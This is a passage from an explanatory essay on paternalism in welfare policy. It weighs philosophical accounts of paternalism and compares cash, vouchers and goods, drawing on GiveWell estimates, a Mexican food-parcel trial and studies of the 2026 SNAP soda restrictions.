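Other philosophers think paternalism does not require interference. MacKay imagines a man whose sister drinks a lot of soda and lets her children do the same. Before they visit, he makes sure there is no soda in the fridge because he does not trust her to decide well. He has taken nothing from her, but he seems to be treating her like a child. Seana Shiffrin also considers it paternalistic for a park ranger to keep a climber off a dangerous path for the sake of the climber's spouse. MacKay reserves the term for cases where the aim is to benefit the person whose judgement is in doubt, since otherwise a great many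 ordinary laws might count as paternalistic.

| Account of paternalism | Does giving food instead of cash count? |
|---|---|
| Mill's target: limiting freedom, against a person's will, for her benefit | No, because the household can refuse |
| Arneson: the interference must be against her will | Probably not, if the household prefers the parcel to nothing |
| Gerald Dworkin: interfering without consent, only for her good | Only if the household was already entitled to cash |
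| Shiffrin: putting one's own supposedly better judgement in place of hers, on a matter that is hers to decide | Yes, if the budget is the parents' business, even when the food is for somebody else's good |
| Hausman: the same substitution, but only for her benefit | Yes, if the food is for the parents' own good and the budget is theirs to decide |
| MacKay: aiming at her good without consent, because of doubts about her judgement | It depends on the official's reason |

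### MacKay's argument

MacKay defines a welfare policy as paternalistic if it aims to improve a citizen's life, she has not consented to it, and it reflects a negative judgement about her ability to make decisions. That judgement must be one of the main reasons for the policy, and officials would not have adopted the policy without it. A policy can also express such a judgement if a reasonable and informed person would see it that way. Consent requires a public act, such as voting for the policy in a referendum. Accepting a food parcel does not count as consent, because a hungry family may have no choice. Telling a pollster that one prefers food does not count either.

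Food aid is therefore not always paternalistic. A government may think it has a duty to make sure everyone can eat, or food may achieve more per dollar, or the local shops may be empty. A work requirement may also reflect the view that people who receive help should contribute something in return. We could find out which kind of reason the official has by asking her whether she would still choose the parcel if she trusted the parents completely.

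If she would not, MacKay thinks she wrongs them, even though they lose nothing, by treating adults as children and her own judgement as superior to theirs. He calls this a *dignitary wrong*. A policy that steers people by threats, penalties or tricks that exploit their biases also involves an *interference wrong*, but giving people information does not. None of this applies to people who are not competent to make the decision in question. MacKay thinks everyone who is competent has an equal claim to run their own life, even if they do it badly.

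Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, replies that "realism cannot be degrading." If people make predictable mistakes, treating them accordingly is no insult. MacKay answers that people would then deserve respect only when they could be trusted not to make mistakes. Conly's reply works better against the objection that paternalism insults people than against the objection that it takes over their decisions. For example, a mother who knows that she runs out of money before market day may not mind hearing it, but may still think the decision is hers.

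The seriousness of the wrong depends partly on how many competent people the policy affects without their consent. For each of them, MacKay lists five things that make it better or worse:

- **How well she decides.** The parcel is less disrespectful if the parents really do struggle with this kind of decision.
- **Whether the dispute is about means or ends.** It is worse to overrule someone's goals than her way of reaching them.
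- **Whether the policy singles people out.** Free school meals for every child say nothing about poor parents in particular, but a parcel only for the poor may.
- **Whether the people affected support it.** Their support is not consent, but it narrows the gap between their wishes and the official's.
- **How far it controls them.** A family can refuse a parcel more easily than it can ignore a large fine.

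Disputes about ends are more common than they look. MacKay imagines a single parent who agrees that work is part of a good life but thinks a rule requiring 20 hours a week gives it too much weight compared with time with her children. The rule overrides one of her ends even though she shares its goal. The same is true of the household that values the extra $50 of food only as much as $30 of other goods. The parents also want healthy children, but that alone does not show that the official is only helping them get what they want.

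MacKay concludes that a paternalistic policy is permissible if the net benefit we can reasonably expect for recipients outweighs the wrong. He admits that only very rough judgements are possible. An insult and three fewer days of illness have no common scale, so two officials could accept his whole list and reach opposite conclusions. The official must also choose a standard for measuring the benefit, and if the parents reject that standard, she may be overruling them on the standard as well as on the policy.

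### Objections from autonomy and from welfare

Bruenig's *Two kinds of anti-paternalism* distinguishes two objections that opponents of the parcel may have. Some object to paternalism because it limits autonomy, and the most extreme of them would oppose a ban on heroin even if it worked. Others object because they think it makes people worse off. They assume that needs vary widely and that people usually know their own, so a standard parcel will suit many families badly.

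Evidence that the restricted option makes people better off can answer only the welfare objection. An average gain may not be enough, because the objection is partly that recipients differ. Suppose the parcel benefits each of seven families by $30 more than cash would, and each of three others by $60 less. The total gain is only $30, and an agency that could identify the three families would do better to give them cash.

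The same evidence cannot refute the autonomy objection, but it can help to show that the benefits outweigh it. MacKay's dignitary wrong remains even if the parcel does a great deal of good. Sen's test can show which objection a critic holds. If she would still object after the parents themselves agreed, a year later, that the food had been better for them, a trial's results will not resolve her objection.

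### Spillovers, poor choices and other people's money

In 2021 the American government temporarily turned its child tax credit into an allowance of $3,000 to $3,600 per child, paid even to parents who did not work. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, writing for RealClearPolicy, opposed making this permanent and challenged the assumption that people always know what is good for them. He argued that people regret some of their choices and that, by mothers' own accounts, half of births outside marriage followed unintended pregnancies. He added that addiction and depression distort judgement, and that the choices people make as teenagers limit their options as adults.

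Much of Winship's case concerns children, neighbours and taxpayers and does not depend on recipients judging poorly, so on most of the definitions above it is not paternalistic. A father might leave home because the allowance will help to support his child, which could be good for him and bad for the child. If fewer people in a neighbourhood work or marry, others may follow their example. Winship also thinks public support comes with obligations. He might be the best judge of how to spend $1 from every American taxpayer, about $150 million in total, but he would have no right to demand it.

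Williams and Medlock (2021), in *Paul Williams and James Medlock on paternalism, market failures, and welfare policy*, reply that people choose badly in some markets, such as health care, and well in others, such as food and rent. In an American study, many people chose insurance plans that were certain to leave them worse off financially than an otherwise identical plan, and patients going for an MRI scan drove past an average of six cheaper providers. On cash transfers, Williams and Medlock cite a review of 19 studies in which transfers reduced total spending on temptations such as alcohol and tobacco, and a study of Canada's child benefit which found that recipients spent more on education, child care, rent and food.

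This is a good answer to the claim that parents will waste the money. It does not address Winship's forecast that some people will stop working or marry less, though he did not say these effects would certainly be large. Average spending also cannot show that every parent puts the children first. But if a few do not, that is a stronger reason to find those families and help their children than to restrict everyone.

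Bryan Caplan would restrict only people who ask for public money. In a 2020 post on Econlib, he called this "ward paternalism." He thinks irresponsibility is a major cause of desperation, so a request for help raises doubts about a person's prudence. He also considers "Help me, but don't presume to tell me how to live my life" a weak demand, unlike "leave me alone." Anyone who dislikes the conditions can decline the aid.

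Caplan's first reason is a factual claim that is less plausible for some recipients than for others. Children are not to blame for being poor, and people born in very poor villages did not end up there through imprudence. His second reason holds only if the money is the taxpayers' to give. If justice requires the transfer, the household can claim the money as its own. Caplan and supporters of basic income therefore both need to argue for their view of whose money it is.

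One reader objected that Britons cannot really opt out of public health care, because they pay taxes for it either way. Caplan faces a similar problem under MacKay's account of consent, in which taking aid one badly needs does not authorise the conditions attached to it. Caplan also recommends endless conditions as "a sneaky route to austerity", because they would put people off claiming. An official who adopts conditions for that reason should not say they are for the recipients' own good.

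### Recipients who want to be bound

The philosophers Joseph Heath and Vida Panitch argue that cash is not a neutral choice, even though people can spend it on whatever they think best. Some people want aid in kind because it limits what they can do later, and cash does not give them that. A mother may know that she will spend any money in the house on Friday or lend it to her brother. She can buy food with cash, but it is harder to guarantee that she won't change her mind. Some of the Ethiopian recipients who preferred food had a similar worry.

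Giving this mother food is not paternalistic if she has asked for it. Similarly, in MacKay's example, the brother who leaves soda out of the fridge is not being paternalistic if his sister asked him to. But the mother's request is no reason to give food to a neighbour who wants cash. The agency could let each family choose food or cash a month ahead and then hold the family to that choice. Glaeser (2005), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, says that the best response to self-control problems is always to give people more ways to control themselves, which adds to their options. Such an offer may still favour one parent over the other if the mother wants to be bound and the father does not.

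### Who judges better?

Even if the parents often choose badly, the official may choose worse. Hausman thinks officials can learn little about any one person from the platitudes about welfare they rely on, such as that health usually matters more than sweets. Someone who has just lost his job may need the chocolate cake more than the fruit. Officials can therefore correct only general kinds of mistake, such as neglecting seat belts, accepting whatever the default is, or deciding in a rage.

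Glaeser argues that evidence of human error should make us more wary of government decisions, because officials make errors too and have less reason to correct them. In the simplest of his three models, a person can put effort into finding out whether a choice is a mistake. Let *K*(*P*) be the cost of having a probability *P* of learning the truth, and let *L* be the loss from the mistake. If there is an even chance beforehand that the choice is a mistake, the household keeps investigating until

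*K*′(*P*) = ½*L*.

An official who gives the household's loss a weight *w*, which is less than 1, stops sooner, when her own probability *π* of learning the truth satisfies

*K*′(*π*) = ½*wL*.

Suppose *K*(*P*) is $50 × *P*² and the mistake would cost the household $160. The household investigates until the marginal cost, 100*P*, reaches $80, which gives it an 80% chance of learning the truth. An official who cares a quarter as much stops when 100*π* reaches $20 and has a 20% chance of learning it.

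In Glaeser's second model, companies spread the errors. A flour mill might find it easier to win over the agency than the households, because persuading one official is cheaper than persuading millions of consumers. The third model compares shoppers with voters. Even a voter who believed she had a 5% chance of deciding an election would have only a twentieth of a shopper's incentive to find out the truth. But if most people are right and err independently, a majority vote can protect the rest from a mistake.

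Glaeser acknowledges that these results depend on the assumptions. An agency can spread the cost of research over many families. If learning about children's diets cost the official in the example a quarter as much as it cost the household, her chance of being right would also be 80%. But the models assume that everyone has the same costs and benefits, which favours the official because one decision then suits all. Her advantage should be greatest on questions with the same answer for many families, such as which worms infect children in the district, and smallest on how a particular family should divide its budget.

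An agency that knows more can also share what it knows. In *Paternalism Is About Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why governments ban dangerous products when they could warn people about them. He imagines shops that sell goods regulators would have banned, but only to customers who pass a test showing they understand that the regulators disapprove. He thinks governments don't allow such shops because people would use them. Regulators think the customers are biased against official advice, and the customers think the regulators are biased. Each group will tend to underestimate its own bias, so Hanson wants evidence about which of them judges better.

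David Balan, who debated him, answers in Overcoming Bias' *Let's Get Ready to Rumble!!* that a government can know more than some citizens about pyramid schemes or poisonous miracle cures without employing geniuses. He would accept the shops if they worked, but doubts that they would. He also thinks a government that does nothing leaves people to advertisers who have been telling them what to want since early childhood. Glaeser's second model suggests that advertisers would try to influence the government too.

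After the debate, in Overcoming Bias' *Disagreement Case Study*, Balan restated Hanson's challenge as two conditions. The government must sincerely want to help, and it must know better than the person does even after she has had the chance to take advice, including the government's. Balan thinks governments can often meet the second condition, and that the main difficulty is whether they will abuse the power. He trusts well-functioning liberal societies to use it with restraint. Hanson replied that such societies might do even better without paternalism.

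Caplan complains in Econlib's *Meta Excess* (2010) that Hanson kept asking who should be trusted when Balan was asking whether using cocaine was a good idea. But the two questions are connected, because strong evidence that a product poisons people is also evidence that its buyers have judged it badly. In the household's case, the official could give the parents the cash and explain why she would have bought food. If she thinks this would fail, she should be able to say whether the parents would misunderstand the advice, distrust it, or understand it and disagree, since only the first two suggest that the parents are mistaken.

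### Bednets, deworming and cash

Advice helps a two-year-old only if her parents act on it. This matters for donors choosing between cash and health programmes such as mosquito nets and deworming pills. Some give cash because it lets recipients decide, even if the health programmes do more good. In 2017, these donors were using estimates that nets were about four times as cost-effective as cash, and deworming about ten times. By those estimates, a donor who chose cash gave up about 75% of the good she could have done with nets, or about 90% of what she could have done with deworming.

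Those figures are out of date. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, reviewed the large one-off payments made by the charity GiveDirectly in five African countries. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) puts them at three to four times its earlier estimate, or 3.3 times in the median country. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) rates a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 16 times its benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) puts past deworming grants in India at roughly 10 times. If the benchmark is still the earlier estimate for cash, we can divide each figure by 3.3:

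| Programme | Good per dollar, compared with cash | Share of the good lost by choosing cash |
|---|---|---|
| Nets, best estimate | 4.8 times | 79% |
| Nets, bottom of the middle range | 1.6 times | 39% |
| Deworming in India | 3.0 times | 67% |

These comparisons are easy to misread. A month after GiveWell raised its estimate for cash, its *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns* still described another grant for nets as 14 times as cost-effective as "unconditional cash transfers", apparently using the old estimate. All the figures also depend on how GiveWell weighs saving lives against raising incomes, which a later section discusses.

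On the best estimates, a donor would prefer cash only if she put extreme weight on autonomy. At the low end of the range for nets, choosing cash would mean giving up 39% of the good, which is a large sacrifice but not an absurd one. Deworming has lost most of its lead, and Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities because the benefits were too uncertain.

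Cost-effectiveness is one argument for nets. Another is that they mainly benefit children, and almost everyone accepts paternalism towards children. Under-fives account for about 76% of malaria deaths in the African region, according to World Health Organization figures in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, and deworming programmes mostly treat schoolchildren. Choosing nets over cash still bypasses the parents, who normally decide what their children need, so some of the objection remains. But the donor can defend her choice by its effect on the child, without having to show that the parents misjudge their own good.

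A treated net also protects neighbours by killing mosquitoes that might have bitten them, a benefit that a family has little reason to consider when deciding whether to buy one. But cash also helps people who don't receive it, because recipients spend it in nearby villages. GiveWell estimates that these gains are worth 60–70% of recipients' own gains in consumption, but it has not yet checked whether it counts similar effects consistently for health programmes. The claim that nets do more for outsiders than cash does is therefore less secure than it was in 2017.

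Nets can also increase autonomy, since a child who survives will make her own choices for decades. This should persuade a donor who wants more autonomy in the world, but not one who thinks she must respect the choices that people can make with this money now. Cash may not serve those choices well either. GiveWell expects to pay about $6 for each extra net that reaches a household, and a father who would buy one at that price may find that no local shop sells it, in which case cash does not give him the option he wants.

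Donors also have a practical reason to be wary of programmes that bypass people's judgement, because charities get less feedback from them. Mass deworming gives pills to healthy children as well as infected ones, and some get stomach aches. If families bought the pills, those who found them useless would stop, and the charity would learn from that. A donor can allow for the missing feedback by requiring stronger evidence or a larger expected benefit before choosing a programme that nobody would pay for. Nets might still meet that standard, but a programme that looked only slightly better than cash would not.

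### Questions for anyone who wants to override

An official who wants to give the parcel against the parents' wishes should be able to answer these questions, in this order:

1. **Would the restriction change what the household consumes?** If the parcel is inframarginal, it probably won't, and the official may be insulting the parents for nothing.
2. **Whose good is it for?** If it is for the children or the neighbours, she should show that they gain, and not rest her case on the parents' bad judgement about their own lives.
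3. **Have the recipients asked for it?** If they have, she isn't overriding them, but she still needs a reason to restrict those who haven't.
4. **What have the parents got wrong?** She should name a mistake they would recognise, and test for it as described earlier.
5. **Would advice, or a choice made in advance, be enough?** If so, she should try that first.
6. **Why would the agency choose better?** It should know something the parents don't and can't easily learn, and should not be serving its suppliers.
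7. **Is the benefit large enough?** It should outweigh the disrespect even on a cautious estimate, and under the mildest restriction that would work.

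## Choosing between cash, vouchers and goods

An official who cannot justify overruling the parents may still have a good reason to send food. To choose between cash, a voucher and a parcel, she can start by asking whether a restriction would change what the household consumes. If it would, she needs to know whether the household would welcome the change or only the payer values it. She should then check whether there would be a reason to give goods even if every recipient always chose well, for example because the village shop has empty shelves.

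### Does a restriction change anything?

In standard theory, an inframarginal transfer works like cash. Gadenne and Singhal explain that a small transfer is more likely to be inframarginal, as is a transfer of a good that the household already buys a lot of and would spend much of any extra income on. A $30 rice voucher will therefore usually work like cash for a poor Indian family, while a $30 voucher for breakfast cereal may not.

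People don't always behave as the theory predicts. Gadenne and Singhal cite a study in which Indonesian households ate more eggs after receiving vouchers for eggs or rice, even though the vouchers were inframarginal. In the Ecuadorian experiment described earlier, food parcels did more to raise calorie intake, while vouchers did more to increase dietary variety. An agency therefore can't rely on budget arithmetic alone. It also has to check the individual items in a parcel, because a parcel can be inframarginal as a whole and still contain things the family would never have bought.

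### Mexico's ten-item parcel

In *Testing Paternalism*, Cunha (2012) analysed a randomised trial of a Mexican food programme in 208 poor villages across eight southern states. Eligible households received a monthly food parcel in some villages, 150 pesos (about $15) a month in others, and nothing in a third group. The parcel contained corn flour, rice, beans, pasta soup, biscuits, fortified milk powder, vegetable oil, lentils, canned fish and breakfast cereal. A woman collected the aid where possible. Interviewers surveyed about 33 households in each village before the programme and again about two years later, when recipients had been getting aid for an average of 12 months.

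The government set the cash payment at 150 pesos, the wholesale cost of the parcel, but the same food would have cost about 205 pesos in local shops. To compare transfers of equal value, Cunha scaled up the effects of the cash in proportion. For example, if 150 pesos had raised a family's food spending by 90 pesos, he would estimate that 205 pesos would raise it by 123. This assumes that families would spend the extra 55 pesos much as they spent the first 150, which is reasonable because 55 pesos is only about 2.5% of their consumption.

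The parcel was inframarginal for every household when measured against total food spending, meaning that it was worth less than the household would have spent on food anyway. After the correction, Cunha found no significant difference between food and cash in their effects on how much food people consumed. If the official had only wanted families to eat more, she could have sent cash.

The individual items had very different effects. Families who received cash already ate plenty of beans, so the beans in the parcel changed little. But those families used much less powdered milk than the parcel contained, so the milk changed what people consumed. Some families who received the parcel reported eating less of an item than they had been given, which suggests that they sold it, gave it away or stored it. Families also cut back on similar foods not in the parcel. If the aim is for children to eat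 more dairy, a tin of milk helps less when the family buys less cheese in response.

Children in the parcel villages consumed more iron and zinc than children in the cash villages, probably because of the fortified milk. This could have been important, since 22% of the young children tested in villages without aid were anaemic. But Cunha found hardly any difference between parcels and cash in anaemia, sickness, height or weight, even though the comparison favoured the parcel by not correcting for its higher value. A year is a short time to detect a difference in height, though extra iron can affect a blood test within months.

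Households spent very little of the cash on alcohol, tobacco or junk food. They spent most of it on nutritious food, such as fruit and vegetables, which the parcel did not contain. The parcel also cost at least 18% more to administer than the cash. But because the government bought wholesale, the parcel gave families food that would have cost them a third more than the 150 pesos, which matters to anyone who would have bought most of it anyway.

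### Ten American states bar soft drinks

The United States ran a larger test in 2026, though not a randomised one. Food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), gave more than 40 million people an average of $187 a month in 2024. Recipients could use their SNAP payment card to buy almost any food or drink in a shop except alcohol and hot meals. Federal officials had refused requests from Minnesota, New York City and Maine to exclude soft drinks or sweets, citing worries about stigma, complexity and uncertain benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration invited states to apply again. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the government should not be "subsidizing people to eat poison".

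Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Utah and West Virginia introduced restrictions on 1 January 2026. Idaho, Oklahoma and Louisiana followed in February, and Texas and Florida in April. All ten states stopped people from buying soda with their benefits, and eight also excluded energy drinks. Recipients could still buy these drinks with their own money.

Standard theory predicts that most households barred from buying soda with their benefits would buy it with their own money instead. For example, a family might get $350 a month in benefits and spend $600 a month on groceries, including $20 on soda. Before the restriction, it might put the soda on the benefit card. Afterwards, it can buy the soda out of the $250 of its own money that it was already spending on groceries, and use the card for $20 of other food. It ends up with the same groceries and the same amount of cash. The economist Diane Schanzenbach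 predicted in 2017 that a ban would change how people paid for soda but probably not how much they bought.

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas (2026), in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, tested this using the shopping receipts of 5,073 households that had received SNAP in late 2025. In the ten states, average soda purchases fell from 185 ounces a month in the second half of 2025 to 158 in the first half of 2026, while elsewhere they fell from 180 to 169. The fall was 16 ounces larger in the ten states, but this comparison treats Texas and Florida as if their restrictions had started in January. After allowing for each state's start date and each household's usual purchases, Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas estimate that the restrictions reduced purchases by 24 ounces (two cans) a month, or 13%.

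They also compared each household's spending on unrestricted food and drink with the average benefit for a household of its size. The quarter of households with the highest ratio were the most likely to have been able to buy soda with their own money without changing anything else. These households bought 40 fewer ounces of soda a month, a fall of 18.5%, although standard theory predicts no change for households that could do this.

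A second study used a different panel of about 15,000 SNAP households and reached almost the same average. Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare*, found that purchases of the excluded drinks fell by 12.4%, or about 34 cans per person a year. Before releasing this result, they asked 336 researchers in economics and public health to predict it. Of these, 29% expected no effect and 12% expected a fall of at least 25%.

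### Why people who could pay bought less

Both studies favour *mental accounting* as an explanation, meaning that people treat money differently according to where it came from or what it is for. SNAP money comes on its own card, so a family may think of it as a food budget. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro had earlier found that an extra dollar of SNAP raises grocery spending by 50 to 60 cents, much more than an extra dollar of cash does. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas add a *labelling effect*, in which the rule changes what people regard as a proper use of the benefit. Once families stop counting soda as part of the food budget, they have to weigh it against petrol and clothes when they spend their cash.

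Allcott and colleagues put this into a model. Suppose a family has $1,000 a month, of which $200 is SNAP. If it treated all its money alike, it would spend $20 on soda, $280 on other groceries and $700 on everything else. With mental accounting, it adds a fraction *β* of the benefit to its budget for eligible groceries, which becomes

$300 + *β* × $200.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that *β* is about 0.18, so the family moves $36 into this budget and takes it away from everything else. It divides each budget in its usual proportions:

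| | All money treated alike | Mental accounting, soda allowed | Mental accounting, soda excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soda | $20.00 | $22.40 | $19.00 |
| Other groceries | $280.00 | $313.60 | $316.00 |
| Everything else | $700.00 | $664.00 | $665.00 |

While soda is eligible, the family spends part of the extra $36 on it. Once soda is excluded, the family buys it from the budget that loses the $36, so spending on soda falls by 15%, even though the family could still afford exactly what it bought before.

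The receipts give this explanation some support. Purchases of excluded drinks fell by 44% on shopping trips where people used the SNAP card and rose by less than 3% on other trips, so people did not make up the difference on separate trips. The card could no longer cover the excluded drinks that people still bought on SNAP trips, so many seem to have paid for them separately at the same till. That fits a survey of SNAP shoppers described in Chain Store Age's *Here's how SNAP restrictions are changing consumer spending*, in which 63% said they would use their own money for soda, though some planned to buy cheaper brands.

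The two studies disagree about who changed most. Allcott and colleagues found a fall of 17% among households that put an above-average share of their groceries on the card, but only 7% among the rest. Their model predicts this, because a larger benefit moves more money between budgets. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found roughly the opposite pattern, with the largest fall among households whose spending most exceeded a typical benefit. But they had to guess each household's benefit from the number of people in it, and the fall of 12.5 ounces they estimated for the quarter of households with the lowest ratio of spending to benefit could be due to chance. Both studies still found a reduction among people who could apparently have gone on buying as before.

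Some rival explanations look unlikely. Recipients in the ten states did not become more worried about the health risks of soda, and the average price they paid for it did not rise. SNAP was also shrinking at the time, but purchases still fell among people who stayed in the programme. A shortage of cash on the day is harder to rule out. A family can spend far more on food than its benefit over a month and still have only its benefit card to pay with on a particular day. Monthly totals would not distinguish that family from one that keeps mental accounts.

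### Would recipients welcome the change?

Even a restriction that reduces soda purchases may not benefit the people who buy less. But in Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 60% of SNAP recipients said they drank soft drinks more often than they should, at least to some extent, and about 30% thought that drinking one every day carried little or no health risk. The restriction may have helped some of these people drink less, as they already wanted to or would have wanted to if they had known the risks.

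But it also affected everyone else. Purchases fell by 13% among people who said they drank too much and by 11% among those who said they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Among SNAP recipients, 18% strongly supported restrictions of this kind and 28% strongly opposed them. Among people not on SNAP, the figures were 34% and 11%. Some recipients may want to drink less soda and still object to the government deciding for them. A state could find out who wants help by letting each recipient choose whether to block soft drinks on their own card.

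Allcott and colleagues also estimated what a nationwide ban on buying sugary drinks with SNAP would be worth to recipients. Based on earlier research, they assumed that Americans would drink about a third less if they had full information and self-control. On that assumption, recipients would gain about $8 each a year from drinking less. This estimate depends on the claim that people drink too much by their own standards, and to judge those standards the researchers counted only the choices people make in advance, not those they make at the shelf. Rizzo and Whitman, the critics of paternalism discussed earlier, would object to favouring the earlier preference over the later one.

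The restrictions also made some recipients feel worse. Surveys before and after the change found that people in the ten states became more likely to feel judged when paying with SNAP, and to say that their state's policies were disrespectful and took away personal freedom. The effects ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, which amounted to about a fifth of a point or less on a five-point scale. In the version of the study that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued, Allcott and colleagues put a price on this stigma with surveys that asked people to value it in money. Their estimates for a nationwide ban give the following annual totals:

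| Effect of a nationwide ban | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Recipients' gain from drinking less | $340 million |
| Stigma | −$430 million to −$660 million |
| *Total for recipients* | −$90 million to −$320 million |
| Savings in publicly funded health care | $800 million |
| *Total for society* | $480 million to $710 million |

If these figures are right, the ban harms recipients and benefits taxpayers. An official could still defend it by arguing that people who receive public money, and whose medical care the public also pays for, can reasonably be asked to accept this harm, but she could not say that the ban is for their own good. It is uncertain, though, whether recipients lose overall. If the harm from stigma were half as large as the surveys suggest, they would gain slightly. People also find it hard to put a monetary value on feeling judged, and they may mind a new rule less after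 a few years.

The health savings are projected from purchases rather than measured. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if a 12.4% fall in retail purchases of sugary drinks lasted ten years and people did not replace the calories with other food, the average adult recipient would lose 0.27 pounds and about 33,000 fewer people would develop type 2 diabetes. But people may replace some of the calories. In states that excluded only some sugary drinks, they made up as much as 39% of the lost calories with drinks that were still eligible, mostly fruit drinks and juices. The study's estimate for all groceries was too imprecise to show whether people bought fewer calories overall.

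### Why the effects may never be known

The federal government approved each state's restrictions for two years, after which the Department of Agriculture has to decide whether to extend them. Ver Ploeg, Guthrie and Heflin (2026), writing for *The Milbank Quarterly*, doubt that the department will have the evidence it needs. None of the 23 states that received approval proposed a randomised trial. Each state also excluded a different set of products, so it will be nearly impossible to tell which exclusions matter. Indiana excludes sugary canned coffee unless it contains milk, and some states exclude chocolate bars but allow those made with flour, such as KitKats.

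No federal survey is large and detailed enough to compare what SNAP recipients buy across states, so researchers have to use commercial panels of volunteers who scan their receipts. These volunteers may not resemble other recipients, and the panels often miss small shopping trips and food eaten away from home. The Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* adds that the government has ended its annual survey of household food security, which would have been the best way to find out whether the restrictions left more people short of food.

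The mix of people on SNAP was also changing. New work requirements and limits on eligibility helped to cut the number of recipients by 11% between July 2025 and April 2026. In Arizona, which one study uses as a comparison for Texas, the number fell by half. If the people who left bought more or less soda than those who stayed, average soda purchases per recipient would change even if nobody changed their habits.

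Ver Ploeg and colleagues expected any effects to be small and worried that researchers would be unable to detect them. The two studies largely answer that worry for purchases, because they used different panels and methods and found similar falls of 13% and 12.4%. However, both panels consist of volunteers and could share the same bias. The studies also leave open the objection that nobody has said what would count as success, and a politician who has not chosen an aim can describe almost any result as a success. A state might be satisfied once public money stops paying for soda, even if people drink just as much, or it might want people to drink less soda, eat better overall or be healthier.

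The restrictions may also change before anyone can measure their long-term effects. On 22 June 2026, in a case brought by SNAP recipients, a federal court struck down the approvals for Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia. It ruled on procedural grounds, so those states could apply again. The ruling left seven of the original ten states with restrictions, and Arkansas joined them in July. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle then counted eight states with bans, ten preparing them and five in litigation. South Carolina, North Dakota, Montana, Ohio and Virginia planned to start between the end of August and 1 October. If they kept to schedule and the courts did not intervene again, 13 states had restrictions in force in December 2026. Wyoming, Missouri, Kansas and Hawaii plan to follow in 2027, and Nevada in 2028.

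### Reasons for goods that need no paternalism

Cunha calls paternalism perhaps the most cited reason for giving goods instead of cash, and the economists Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari reviewed the research on it in 2008. But there are others. Which of them apply depends on what a transfer does, and Gadenne and Singhal compare the main forms on three features:

| Form of transfer | Restricts what people can get | Keeps its value when prices rise | Adds to local supply |
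|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | No | No | No |
| Voucher for a sum of money | Yes | No | No |
| Voucher for a quantity of goods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many recipients said that one reason they preferred food was that it protected them from rising prices. A $150 food voucher would not give them that protection, but a voucher for 50 kg of rice would, as would cash payments that rise with prices. If the shops have no rice, the agency has to bring some in.

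*Self-selection.* Goods can discourage people who don't need help from claiming it. Suppose an agency that cannot check incomes offers a sack of coarse flour to anyone who queues for an hour. The flour is worth $20 to a poor family and $5 to a richer one that prefers better bread. If each family values an hour of its time at $10, only the poor one will queue. Both would queue for $20 in cash. But the poor family gains only $10 from a $20 sack, and a mother too ill to queue gets nothing. Gadenne and Singhal know of no study showing that low-quality goods or queues target aid this way. In the Mexican trial, the government chose recipients with a means test, and almost everyone who qualified took the aid.

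Free health care can be a more humane way to target aid at the sick. If ten of 100 families include someone who needs a $1,000 treatment, an agency with $10,000 could give every family $100, but this would leave the sick far short of what they need. It could instead offer the treatment free. Healthy people have no use for it, so the money would reach the ten families without the agency having to decide who is telling the truth about being ill. This reasoning, which goes back to a 1982 paper by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, does not assume that anyone would spend cash badly. It works less well for things that healthy people also want, such as spectacles with fashionable frames.

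Cash increases demand in local shops, which can raise prices, while goods from outside increase supply, which can lower them. If a cash programme raises the price of rice by 10%, a neighbour who receives no aid and spends $100 a month on rice has to pay $110 for the same amount. Delivering rice instead would lower the price, which would help her but hurt a farmer who sells rice. Some economists have therefore recommended goods in places where the sellers are richer than the buyers and hard for the government to tax. Gadenne and Singhal point out that many poor households also produce food, so the sellers may be poor themselves.

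Most studies find that transfers of any form have little or no effect on prices. The exceptions come from places that trade little with the outside world. Cash raised food prices substantially in remote villages in the Philippines. In less developed Mexican villages, cash raised food prices while parcels lowered them. In such places, the losses to neighbours may outweigh the gains to recipients, so an evaluation that counts only recipients can be badly wrong.

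Parents control the cash, but the people a programme is meant to help may be children or pregnant women. Giving food for a child's sake assumes that the food will reach her and do her more good than whatever her parents would have bought. Children whose families received the Mexican parcel did get more iron and zinc, but they were not measurably healthier than those whose families received cash. A programme aimed at anaemia might do better to test children's blood and treat those who need it than to send every family ten kinds of food.

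### The household again

Suppose the household would spend $220 on food if it received $150 in cash. According to standard theory, the parcel would make no difference, so the official should send whichever is cheaper to deliver. Mental accounting makes this less certain. If the household treated the parcel as the American families in Allcott and colleagues' model treat SNAP, it would spend 18% of $150, or $27, more on food than it would with cash. The official should not rely on the exact figure, because a food parcel differs from a SNAP payment card, but she should check what similar households do before concluding that the form of the transfer doesn't matter.

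If the household would spend only $100 on food, the parcel gives it $50 more food than it would choose. The parents value that extra food at $30, so for now only the payer values the change. The parents might feel differently after six months of better meals. To find out, the agency could give some families the parcel and others cash for six months, then ask both groups which they would want next. Asking both groups matters because people tend to prefer whatever they have been receiving.

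If the parents still want cash, the official should say what other reason she has for sending the parcel, because the best transfer depends on the reason. If the market is often empty, she should send food, perhaps only in the months when it is empty. If prices swing widely, she could let the parents choose between the parcel and cash that rises with prices. If she worries that the youngest child is short of iron, she could send $20 worth of fortified milk and $130 in cash. The family might get more milk than it wanted, but the parents would still decide how to spend most of the money.

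## Reading trial results when people value the outcomes differently

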